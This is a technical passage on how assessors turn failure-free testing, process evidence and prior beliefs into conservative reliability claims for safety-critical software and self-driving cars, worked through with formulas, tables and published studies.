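Multiplying the chances of passing each test is valid only if the outcome of one test does not affect the next. Reactor protection systems often come close to meeting this condition, because they return to the same initial state after each demand. The Linux kernel does not, because it deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random numbers, and data from the previous run can remain there. Software that needs to remember earlier inputs may still meet the condition. Ladkin and Littlewood consider a function that stores temperature readings to detect a rapid rise. They treat calculating the rise and responding to it as separate steps, and the protective response depends only on the value it receives.

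Outcomes can also be correlated because they occur in the same conditions. A car may drive thousands of easy miles on clear, empty roads, then make one mistake after another in a storm.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculated what such links do to a claim. They used a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973, which has two parameters. One is the pfd, x, and the other is λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster together and so do successes. The probability of passing n tests in a row is

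(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

For small x this is roughly e^(−(1 − λ)xn), so each test is worth only 1 − λ of an independent one. If failures come in bursts of ten on average, λ is 0.9 and the assessor needs ten times as many tests, or 30/p instead of 3/p. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 99.99% chance of passing them all, however many there are. Salako and Zhao suggest that something like this could happen in practice if the test inputs are all unusually easy or the checking software cannot recognise the failures.

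An assessor does not know λ, but can state a probability φ that the outcomes cluster. Salako and Zhao then apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which finds the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's stated beliefs. In a companion paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which the assessor has 75% prior confidence (θ) that the pfd meets an engineering goal (ε) of 10⁻⁵, and the claim is a pfd below b = 10⁻⁴. For a clean record, their result is very nearly

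confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ(1 − b)]

The table compares an assessor who is certain of independence with one who gives clustering a 5% probability.

| Failure-free tests | Confidence if φ = 0 | Confidence if φ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 36,000 | 98.7% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.07% |

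In the last column, more failure-free tests first raise confidence and then destroy it, because even a good system is expected to fail occasionally. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would fail about ten times in a million tests, and has only about one chance in 22,000 of not failing at all. A faulty test that passes everything would produce a failure-free record almost every time, so it becomes the better explanation as the record grows.

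The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that a good system only just meets its goal. If an assessor had reason to think the pfd might be far lower, confidence would start to fall later, but it would still fall. Salako and Zhao proved that if the prior for the pfd is a continuous curve, any belief in clustering eventually drives the conservative confidence to zero. Belief in the opposite pattern, where failures and successes tend to alternate, made no visible difference when the record was clean.

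Claims at high confidence levels are especially sensitive to doubt about whether the tests are independent. In another example, 100,000 clean tests support a pfd bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the tests are known to be independent. A 0.35% probability of clustering weakens the bound to 0.1, which is about 2,000 times worse. A 99% claim leaves 1% for all the alternatives combined, and the possibility of a test that cannot fail is enough to use up that 1%.

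If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off at θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ] rather than collapsing, because a fault-free system would also pass every test. If the 75% prior confidence in the table were confidence that the system is fault-free, the limit would be 94%, so even endless testing would not support a 95% claim. Salako and Zhao do not think this argument applies to self-driving cars, because the cars rely on imperfect machine learning.

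A few failures can help. One isolated failure rules out the most damaging explanation, that the system either always passes or always fails, because such a system cannot produce a mixed record. Confidence can then rise towards certainty, but every failure greatly increases the testing needed. If the assessor thought clustering was at least as likely as meeting the engineering goal, isolated failures reduce the conservative confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it.

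When a record contains failures, the assessor may be able to see that they cluster at one time, in one place or in one kind of weather. A record with no failures gives no such sign, so the assessor has to examine how the testers chose the inputs and whether a bad system could have passed. Past a certain point, this examination is more useful than further tests.

### The log has to be detailed enough

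Many logs record that a system failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how this affects a claim about a self-driving car's safety monitor. The main driving software proposes a movement, and the monitor either allows it or intervenes. A needless intervention is a false alarm, and allowing a dangerous movement is a missed alarm. Analysts can usually judge an allowed movement from what happened next, but to judge an intervention they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it.

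The assessors in the example start 90% confident that at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the monitor's decisions are wrong. They believe neither kind of error can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, and they want 95% confidence in whatever bound they claim. As long as the monitor makes no errors, a coarse log is as good as a detailed one.

The difference appears after an error. Suppose the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in some bound, and then one wrong one. An assessor whose log does not show the type of error needs about 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who knows the type needs about 10¹³. For 10,000 cars running non-stop, each making ten decisions a second, that means 28 hours in the first case and three years in the second. An assessor who knows the type but has set a minimum only for the two error probabilities combined can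 never regain 95% confidence.

The assessor with less information ends up more optimistic, even though both take the most pessimistic view their beliefs allow, because knowing the type of error makes a more pessimistic view possible. Suppose the error was a missed alarm. Perhaps nearly all of a good monitor's errors are false alarms, and it misses an alarm only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. Missed alarms would then be about 100,000 times rarer than errors of any type, so a single one would be strong evidence that the monitor is not a good one. The assessor with the coarse log cannot conclude this, since the error might have been a false alarm.

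CBI therefore guarantees a cautious answer only for the data and model the assessor gives it. When logs are too coarse to show each error's type, Salako and Muhammad suggest repeating the calculation for every possible combination of error types and reporting the lowest confidence. With two errors of unknown type, there are three combinations.

Nobody could measure a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵, but raising it a thousandfold, to 10⁻¹², reduces the 10¹³ decisions by only about 60%. A more serious limitation is that the calculation assumes analysts have labelled every decision correctly, which is doubtful when the label depends on a simulation of what would have happened.

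### Why disengagement counts are a poor measure of safety

People often compare self-driving fleets by counting disengagements, which occur when a human safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. This count has the same weakness as the coarse log, because it combines necessary takeovers with needless ones. It also omits the most important cases, in which the car made a dangerous mistake and nobody took over.

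Suppose two fleets drive 100,000 miles each, and each meets 20 situations in which the car will crash unless the driver takes over. Drivers in the first fleet take over 200 times and catch 19 of the 20. Drivers in the second take over only 15 times, each time to prevent a crash, and miss the other five. The second fleet has fewer than a tenth as many disengagements as the first but five times as many crashes.

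The number of takeovers also depends on company policy and the route. A company can lower it by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes the testing more dangerous, or by choosing easier roads. Analysts can get a better measure by simulating what would have happened without each takeover and counting the collisions. This requires assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and it still misses dangerous mistakes that did not lead to a takeover. Neither measure is available once the vehicles operate without a safety driver.

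### A checklist for assessors

- **Failure:** Write down what counts as a failure before looking at the record, and include failures that happened to be harmless.
- **Exposure:** Find out which version ran, where, for how many separate runs and for how long at a stretch.
- **Match:** List the situations expected in future use and how often each will arise. Add the share of any that the record lacks to the claimed bound, or test them separately.
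- **Hidden dependence:** Change the surroundings on purpose, for example by blocking signals or altering the date, and see whether the system still works.
- **Detection:** Cause some known failures and check that the log captures them. Compare the log with complaints, repairs and insurance claims.
- **Independence:** Confirm that each run starts from the same state. Look for failures that cluster, and ask how a bad system could have passed every test.
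- **Doubt:** Recalculate with a small probability that the outcomes are correlated. If further clean tests lower the result, examine the tests before running more.
- **Detail:** Record the type of every failure. Where the type is unknown, try every combination and use the lowest confidence.

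## Turning process and design evidence into a prior belief

Even when the operating record is valid, the prior can determine the conclusion. The two assessors in the earlier example saw the same test results but ended with different confidence because they started with different beliefs about the supplier's methods. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an assessor needs to state only part of such a belief, usually as two numbers. The engineering goal (ε) is the failure rate the developers aimed for, and the prior confidence (θ) is the probability, before any operation, that they achieved it.

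Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest how to choose both numbers, the goal and θ, for a self-driving car. The goal might be a death rate 100 or 1,000 times lower than that of human drivers. To set θ, the assessor looks at similar systems that passed similar checks and finds the fraction that proved as good as the checks implied after long use. The assessor then reduces that fraction somewhat in case the historical data are unreliable. To use such a group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class, the assessor has to know how many of the systems succeeded and whether the new system is of the same kind.

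### Counting past successes

Littlewood and Strigini calculated in 1993 how much a perfect record says about a development method. They treated each project as an independent trial with the same unknown probability of success, p, where success means that the product meets its reliability requirement. Before seeing any results, they gave every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. After n successes in n projects, the weight on each value is proportional to pⁿ, and the average of p is

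P(next project succeeds) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

Nine successes in nine projects give 10/11, or about 0.91. Reaching 0.95 takes 18 successes and reaching 0.99 takes 98, which is more than most organisations will ever have in one line of safety-critical work. If one of the nine projects had failed, the result would be 9/11, or about 0.82.

Even these figures may be too high. With no projects at all, the formula gives one half, so an assessor who knows nothing about a method would give its first product an even chance of meeting the requirement, however strict. A more sceptical assessor might start at 10%, with weights proportional to (1 − p)⁸. The formula then becomes (n + 1)/(n + 10), so nine successes give only 0.53, and it takes 890 successes to reach 0.99. Littlewood and Strigini saw no good reason to start higher than one half, because people had often made strong claims for software methods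 with little evidence. An assessor who started much higher would learn little from one more success.

They considered their assumptions "probably optimistic". Most of the ways in which the assumptions can fail do make θ too high:

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|
| All values of p are equally likely at first | Few methods can meet a very strict goal | Too high |
| Every project has the same chance of success | The team improves, or its best people leave | Too low if it improves, too high if they leave |
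| Projects succeed or fail independently | They reuse the same code, so nine successes may amount to one | Too high, unless the new system reuses that code too |
| The count includes every project | The supplier leaves out products it cancelled or withdrew | Too high |
| Each earlier product is known to have succeeded | Its record is too short to show this | Too high |
| The new system is of the same kind | It is larger, newer in design or used differently | Usually too high |

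### Correcting for short records and doubtful similarity

An assessor can put numbers on the last two rows. Usually nobody knows that an earlier product met its goal, only that it has not failed yet. Suppose good products practically never fail, while bad ones fail once in a million hours on average. If c is the chance that a bad product completes its recorded hours without a failure, the probability of each clean record is p + (1 − p)c instead of p. For a supplier with nine clean products, this gives:

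| Failure-free hours per product | Chance that a bad product has a clean record | θ for the next product |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 37% | 0.86 |
| 3 million | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10 million | under 0.01% | 0.91 |

In the first row, nine apparent successes raise θ only from 0.50 to 0.57, because bad products would usually have looked just as good.

Similarity is harder to judge. Littlewood and Strigini asked how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Even without a measure of similarity, an assessor can state a probability that the new system belongs with the old ones. If that probability is 80%, and the nine earlier products ran for a million hours each, a cautious θ is 0.8 × 0.86, or 0.69. This gives the new system no credit if it is of a different kind.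 Together, the two corrections lower the original 0.91 by about a quarter.

*Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) presents a more formal model that does not require a complete prior. It assumes that a development process yields some unknown share of fault-free products. The assessor states how much they doubt that this share reaches each of two levels, and the model gives the largest doubts that could remain once earlier products have passed all their tests. For example, the assessor might start with a 5% doubt that the share is at least 0.9 and a 10% doubt that it is at least 0.99.

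| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Pfd of a faulty product | Doubt about 0.9 | Doubt about 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1 million | 10⁻³ | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.05% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 4.96% | 9.96% |
| 50 | 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3% | 5.5% |

When ten products have each passed 10,000 demands without failure, testing them a hundred times longer makes almost no difference if faulty products fail once in 1,000 demands, because hardly any faulty product would have passed the first 10,000. Testing 50 products instead of ten helps a great deal. But if faulty products fail only once in a million demands, 10,000 failure-free demands on each of ten products provide almost no information about the process.

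The last column cannot fall below 5.3%, however many products there are, because the true share might be slightly below 0.99 and no record could distinguish that from 0.99 itself. For the same reason, an assessor who states only one doubt learns nothing from any record. Even a strong belief about the process leaves some doubt about the next product. Being 98% sure that at least 90% of products are fault-free supports, by itself, a θ of only 0.88. Zhao and colleagues present these numbers as an illustration, since nobody would know the pfd of a faulty product in advance.

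### What the data on standards show

Few companies have nine comparable products with long records, so assessors often fall back on a much larger reference class, such as all software developed to a given standard. This would work if somebody had measured how often such software meets its goal.

Developers often claim a level of reliability because they followed the practices that a standard prescribes for it, but Littlewood and Strigini found no evidence in 2000 that following the practices implies that reliability. In aviation, for example, *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) reports that the 1992 edition of the guidance, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, and 65 for Level B, one step less critical. The tolerable rates for these two kinds of failure are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ per hour. Level A also requires more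 independent checking, but nobody has shown that this and the one extra objective reduce the failure rate a hundredfold.

*The Efficacy of DO-178B* (Daniels, 2014) reports finding no published defect rates by level. The closest evidence it cites is a 2003 report by Andy German on static analysis of software for the C-130J, a military transport aircraft. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. The programming language seemed to matter more. C code had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK, a restricted form of Ada, had the lowest, at one anomaly per 250 lines. An anomaly in the source code may never cause a failure, so this does not show that the levels are equally reliable, but it gives an assessor no grounds for a higher θ at Level A.

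Evidence on test coverage is similarly limited. At Level A, developers have to achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means testing that each condition in a decision can change its outcome independently. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, an article based on the National Research Council's study, called this extremely costly and said that studies had yet to confirm its benefits. Rushby pointed out that MC/DC may help indirectly, because developers have to write very detailed requirements to derive the tests from, and because measuring coverage reveals code that can never run. Neither argument includes an estimate of the failure rate.

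Field failure rates exist for a few systems. Besides the avionics estimates above, Littlewood and Strigini cited a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for potentially safety-related functions in some control and monitoring systems. Such figures show what careful developers can achieve, but not how often they fall short, which is what θ depends on.

Daniels proposed an experiment to fill part of the gap. One team would take existing open-source software and verify it to Level D. Another would verify the same software to Level C and then do the extra work for B and A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds. The experiment would test whether the higher levels remove more defects at all, but it would not give failure rates in use.

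### The argument from aviation's safety record

The main defence of process evidence is that aircraft software has an excellent safety record. When Rushby revised his paper in 2012, no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, and Daniels reported the same two years later for a world fleet of over 22,000 jets. Rushby gave several reasons why the standards might have contributed to this record. Investigators examine every accident, and later standards incorporate what they learn. New aircraft resemble old ones, with major changes only every 10 or 20 years. The few companies that build these systems have long experience, and specialists approved by the regulator follow each project from inside the company.

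These conditions would also make a good reference class. But Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers might build safe software with or without a standard, and participants at a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised thought the best teams would. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and it would be hard to measure, because standards change, assessors differ in strictness and many systems are used too little to reveal rare failures.

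For choosing θ, it does not matter whether the standard causes the reliability. If only competent companies manage to comply, compliance is still good evidence. But the correlation between compliance and reliability can disappear when the industry changes. Rushby worried that aircraft makers were outsourcing software to companies without a tradition of safety and supervising them less closely. Compliance by a new kind of supplier would be weaker evidence than the historical record suggests.

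The record was also less reassuring than the absence of crashes implied. Daniels described a Boeing 777 on which a faulty unit upset the aircraft in flight, after which the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally. Pilots therefore deserve some of the credit for the record. Then in 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after an automatic function responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The function was behaving as specified. This fits Rushby's earlier observation that essentially all failures of flight software came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Much of DO-178 concerns whether the code meets its requirements, so compliance is weaker evidence that the requirements themselves are right.

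Rushby also tried to estimate from the record how often Level A software contains a dangerous fault. He reasoned that the chance of a failure is at most the chance that the software is faulty times the chance that faulty software fails. He put the overall failure rate of recent software at roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, based on the known incidents, and thought extensive testing of whole aircraft might have kept the failure rate of faulty software below 10⁻³. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives a one in 10,000 chance that the software is faulty, so θ, the probability that it has no such fault, is 0.9999.

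That is far too high to use. The record constrains only the product of the two factors, and a one in 100 chance of a fault that causes failures at 10⁻⁵ would fit it equally well. The number of known incidents is also evidence against it. Rushby mentions one accident and several incidents involving software. If even three of these involved different Level A programs, a fault rate of one in 10,000 would suggest that some 30,000 such programs were in service.

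The National Research Council objects to process evidence because even the best organisations can produce seriously flawed software. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* describes an example, a radiotherapy machine certified by the US Food and Drug Administration whose badly engineered software led to fatal overdoses in Panama in 2001. But one such case shows only that θ is below 1. The same article says that individual companies can predict defect rates within a product family from their own past data. A supplier's record with closely related products is therefore the best available source for θ, and compliance with a standard adds most when it shows that the supplier still works as it did when it built those products.

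### Asking experts for θ

When no count is available, the assessor must rely on judgement. Salako and Muhammad describe how experts can review the evidence on a team's competence, methods and tools, then say how surprised they would be by various successes and failures. An analyst translates the answers into probabilities. No uniquely correct value of θ exists, so the process is meant to make the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias. Risk analysts used formal methods of this kind in NUREG-1150, a set of nuclear risk assessments, where experimental data were lacking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has a manual on the subject, *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*.

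Some analysts divide the judgement into smaller parts. Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, for nuclear plant software. It uses the quality of each development stage to estimate how many defects remain, then converts that estimate into a probability of failure. *Application of a bayesian belief network model to reliability assessment* applies this approach to a prototype reactor protection system, using a checklist and expert judgement to rate the development and checking work.

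A network like this makes it easier to see where two experts disagree, but it still requires expert judgement. Its last step, inferring reliability from the number of remaining defects, is doubtful because some faults cause failures far more often than others.

An expert is well calibrated if the statements to which she assigns a 90% probability turn out to be true nine times in ten. Checking this takes many statements with known outcomes. If only 80% of such statements are true, she still has a 38% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. With 50 statements, her chance of scoring at least 90% falls to 5%. But for a goal of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, establishing a single outcome takes at least 30 million failure-free hours, so an expert is unlikely to accumulate 50. Analysts can instead test experts on related questions, such as the failure rates of mature products. However, companies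 rarely publish those rates, and an expert who does well on such questions may still be overconfident about a new system.

An assessor can ask each expert for a count as well as a percentage, such as how many of 20 systems built and checked like this one would miss the goal. An expert who has said 95% should expect one, but may hesitate to name 19 that would meet it. Each expert should answer before hearing the others. Experts should not see the operating record that will later update the prior, or that evidence will be counted twice. If they still disagree, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the whole calculation for each defensible value of θ. A claim that holds at θ = 0.9 but not at 0.6 depends more on the experts' judgment than on the testing.

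### What the standards ask of learned components

For a learned component, the assessor likewise needs to know how many earlier components, trained and checked in a similar way, met a similar goal in long use. The standards for road vehicles call for a good deal of evidence, but not for this count.

ISO 26262, the baseline standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. The rating determines how rigorously they must develop and check the system, down to individual software units. The standard works poorly for a neural network that overlooks a pedestrian, because every part of the system may be working as designed.

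Salako and Muhammad describe three newer documents that address that problem. ISO 21448 (2022) covers functions that are inadequate but not broken, and calls for design, verification and validation measures for driving functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both earlier standards to AI and provides a framework for arguing that an AI-based system is safe. UL 4600 (second edition, 2022) provides a structure for examining the evidence behind an autonomous product's safety claims.

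A developer who follows these documents should produce a clearer argument and overlook fewer hazards, but all three are too new to have a long record. ISO/PAS 8800 has existed for about two years. In that time, 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day would cover 73 million hours, enough to support a bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour if nothing went wrong and nobody changed the software. That would count as one success, for which the formula for past successes gives 0.67. For now, compliance is a reason to take a supplier's evidence seriously, but it doesn't justify a particular value of θ.

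### What tests and proofs of neural networks contribute

Assessors of a learned component can draw on independent tests, robustness analyses, development records and experience with comparable systems. Published evaluations of comparable systems report many errors. Salako and Muhammad cite an evaluation of 16 pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, in which every detector made mistakes, and a later comparison using street scenes from 27 cities, in which strong neural networks still missed some pedestrians. These studies are several years old, and missing a pedestrian in one image need not cause an accident, because a car takes many images a second. Their results are still a reason to give a learned detector no credit for being fault-free.

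For a given image, formal verification may be able to prove that changing the pixels by up to a small, stated amount never alters the network's answer. This property, called local robustness, does not show that the answer was right, because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

The zero-failure rule also applies to local robustness. Suppose testers draw 30,000 images at random from real use, and the network classifies every one correctly and provably keeps its answer under small changes. They can then be 95% confident, in the classical sense, that the network would fail on either count for fewer than one in 10,000 future images. Ordinary testing on the same images would give the same bound on errors. The proofs add assurance about small changes, but they could tighten the bound only if testers knew how much of real use falls within the verified neighbourhoods.

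Zhao and colleagues noted that developing many products takes far more work than running many tests. Learned components have an advantage here as a reference class, because a developer can train the same network 50 times from different random starting points. If all 50 versions perform well, luck in training is unlikely to cause trouble. But the versions share the same data and labels, so a situation missing from the data could cause them all to fail. They also provide little evidence of how often a new dataset or task leads to a good product.

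A high θ is easier to justify for a simple safety subsystem than for the network it supervises. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a self-driving car could come from parts with limited functions, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. Engineers might be able to build these parts without machine learning and check them by conventional methods. That confidence extends to the whole car only if the subsystem acts whenever the learned part fails dangerously. If the subsystem depends on the same learned perception to detect the danger, it may also miss it.

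Some monitors are themselves learned, and justifying a high θ for one would take a great deal of evidence. Salako and Muhammad's earlier example used a prior confidence of 90%, chosen for illustration. To justify that figure by counting, an assessor would need eight earlier monitors of the same kind, each with about 28 billion decisions and no errors. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second, could produce 28 billion decisions in just over three days. But decisions a tenth of a second apart are far from independent, so the record would be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

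## Combining the prior with failure-free operation conservatively

An assessor who has chosen an engineering goal (ε) and a prior confidence (θ) has stated only the probability that the failure rate is no higher than ε. Bayes' theorem requires a full prior distribution over possible failure rates. The assessor can either choose a convenient distribution that fits the stated probability or calculate the most pessimistic result that any such distribution could give.

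### How a convenient curve decides the answer

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a driverless car will meet a goal of no more than 1.09 fatal accidents per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human death rate that RAND used. Analysts often choose a standard distribution that fits such a belief because it makes the algebra easy. With an exponential distribution, the probability of exceeding the goal is 0.1, the probability of exceeding twice the goal is 0.1², and the probability of exceeding a hundred times the goal, which is the human rate, is 0.1¹⁰⁰. Although the assessor allowed a 10% chance of missing the goal, this prior leaves almost no chance that the car is worse than a human driver, so no test driving would be necessary. Even a much more spread-out prior, the gamma distribution with a = 0.1, puts the chance of a car worse than a human driver below one in a trillion.

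Priors meant to express ignorance also give different results. Zhao and colleagues used two of them for comparison. The uniform prior, called the flat prior earlier, reproduces RAND's requirement of 275 million miles without a death. The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to rates near zero, which alone lowers the requirement by 99 million miles, to about 176 million.

Even when the average pfd is fixed, the choice of prior still affects the result. Salako and Zhao give three beta priors, all with an average pfd of 10⁻⁴, under which an assessor is 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 failure-free demands, the averages fall to 6.7 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁶ respectively.

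Observing enough failures would eventually correct for a badly chosen prior distribution. But a record with no failures fits every sufficiently low failure rate about equally well, so it cannot show which prior was right.

### The worst prior that fits the stated belief

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) require only that the prior match the assessor's belief that the failure rate is at most ε with probability θ, rather than choosing a single prior distribution. Infinitely many priors satisfy this constraint. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) considers all of them and reports the lowest confidence that any would give, after the test, that the failure rate is at most some bound p.

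A theorem gives the worst prior, so there is no need to try each one. This prior assigns probability θ to a failure rate of exactly ε, which just meets the goal, and probability 1 − θ to a rate just above p, which just misses the claim.

The proof starts from any prior that fits and divides the possible rates into three ranges: up to ε, from ε to p, and above p. Within each range, some single rate gives the same chance of a clean record as the range does on average. Moving all of the range's probability to that rate leaves the answer unchanged, so the proof only has to consider priors with three points.

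The assessor's belief fixes the probability of the lowest range at θ, but not how the remaining 1 − θ is split between the other two ranges. Probability in the middle range supports the claim, so moving it above p always lowers confidence in the claim. The worst prior therefore puts no probability in the middle range.

Two points remain, and the last step is to place them. A clean record is less likely at higher rates. Confidence is lowest when the good system is as bad as the belief allows, at ε, and the bad system is as good as it can be while still breaking the claim, just above p. After n failure-free miles or demands, the result is

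confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This is the earlier formula for possibly correlated tests with the doubt about independence, φ, set to zero.

To find how much testing a claim needs, it helps to work with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If c is the confidence wanted, the formula becomes

c/(1 − c) = θ/(1 − θ) × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

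Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, gives

n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

### Trading prior confidence against miles

For the driverless car, p is the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. With θ = 0.9 and a 95% confidence target, the numerator is ln 19 − ln 9, or 0.747. Dividing by p − ε, or 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, gives 69 million miles without a death. With θ = 0.1, the numerator is ln 19 + ln 9, or 5.14, and the requirement rises to 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues published both figures, and the same formula gives the rest of the table.

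| Prior confidence (θ) | Miles without a death for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million | 852 million |
| 10% | 476 million | 629 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 426 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 222 million |
| 95% | none | 153 million |
| Zero-failure rule, with no prior | 275 million | 422 million |

An assessor with θ = 0.5 gets a figure close to RAND's because even odds add nothing to the calculation (ln 1 = 0). With a weaker prior, CBI requires more driving than RAND did. Each doubling of the prior odds reduces the required driving by about 64 million miles.

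CBI also requires more failure-free driving than the zero-failure rule when the claimed rate p is close to the engineering goal ε, because p − ε is then very small. With θ = 0.9 and a target of 95%, this happens for any claim less than about a third above ε. For a claim stricter than ε, no amount of driving is enough. The assessor has said nothing about how likely such low rates are, so the worst prior gives them zero probability, which failure-free driving cannot raise. To support such a claim, the assessor must justify another belief, such as 50% confidence in a rate ten times lower than ε.

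If the claim is well above ε, a very strict goal does little to reduce the failure-free miles required. Making the car's goal a tenth of the human rate instead of a hundredth raises the requirement only from 69 to 76 million miles. If the looser goal allowed the assessor to defend θ = 0.93 instead of 0.9, the requirement would fall to 36 million. An assessor should therefore look for the goal that the process evidence supports most convincingly, which may not be the strictest one the developers set.

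The method gives quite practical test lengths when requirements are modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles such as those inspecting offshore rigs, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claim of 10⁻³. At θ = 0.9, about 830 failure-free miles are enough for 95% confidence, compared with 3,000 under the zero-failure rule.

### What one failure does

A failure changes which prior is worst. If x is the failure rate per mile, the chance of one failure in n miles is proportional to x(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. This chance is small for a bad car, which should have failed more often, and also for a nearly perfect car, which should hardly ever fail. The worst prior therefore sets the good car's failure rate at the lowest value the assessor thinks possible, instead of at ε, because a failure is then the strongest evidence that the car is not the good one.

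The assessor now has to state that lowest rate, or floor. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, on the grounds that a tyre or engine can fail on a highway even if the software is perfect. For one failure and a floor f, the requirement is approximately

n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ)) + ln(p/f)] / p

In the car example, ln(p/f) is 16.2, and the other two terms total 0.747. One death therefore raises the requirement at θ = 0.9 from 69 million miles to 1.56 billion. Under a uniform prior, the requirement after one death would be about 435 million miles.

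Most of that jump depends on the floor, which nobody can measure.

| Lowest rate considered possible | Miles for 95% confidence after one death, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (the engineering goal itself) | 496 million |
| 10⁻¹² | 921 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.56 billion |
| Zero | No mileage is enough |

The gap between methods is just as wide when the record includes many deaths. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim of being 20% better than human drivers, with 43 deaths on record. CBI required 79 billion miles, about 16 times the 5 billion that RAND had calculated for the same claim.

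Waymo's record shows how much a single death can raise the mileage required. Suppose an assessor could justify θ = 0.9 for a goal of one hundredth of the 2024 human rate, which was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. With no deaths, Waymo would have needed 63 million miles for 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers, and it had driven more than four times that by June 2026. With one death and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, it needs 1.42 billion miles, compared with 395 million under the classical calculation.

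Zhao and colleagues also consider a developer who attributes a death to bad luck and asks to keep testing the same car. They calculate how many more miles without a death would restore the claim it had supported before. If the death follows 69 million miles without one, the car needs about 1.5 billion more. If it follows 760 million, which would have supported a claim ten times stricter, the car needs nearly 13 billion more. As the record before the death gets longer, the extra mileage peaks at about 66 billion, then falls and levels off at 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, which is the average distance between deaths for a car that just meets its goal.

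### The chance of failure on the next demand

An engineer calculating the risk of a whole plant needs a single probability that the protection system will fail when called on, and confidence in a bound doesn't provide that. The probability should already account for the assessor's doubts.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced CBI to provide that figure. Its example was the licensing of the Sizewell B reactor, whose primary protection system originally had to achieve a pfd of 10⁻⁴. The experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so they could claim 10⁻³ and safely treat it as the true value. Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is justified.

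Before any testing, it almost never is. The assessor is sure with probability θ that the pfd is at most ε, and in the worst case the remaining systems fail on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

θε + (1 − θ)

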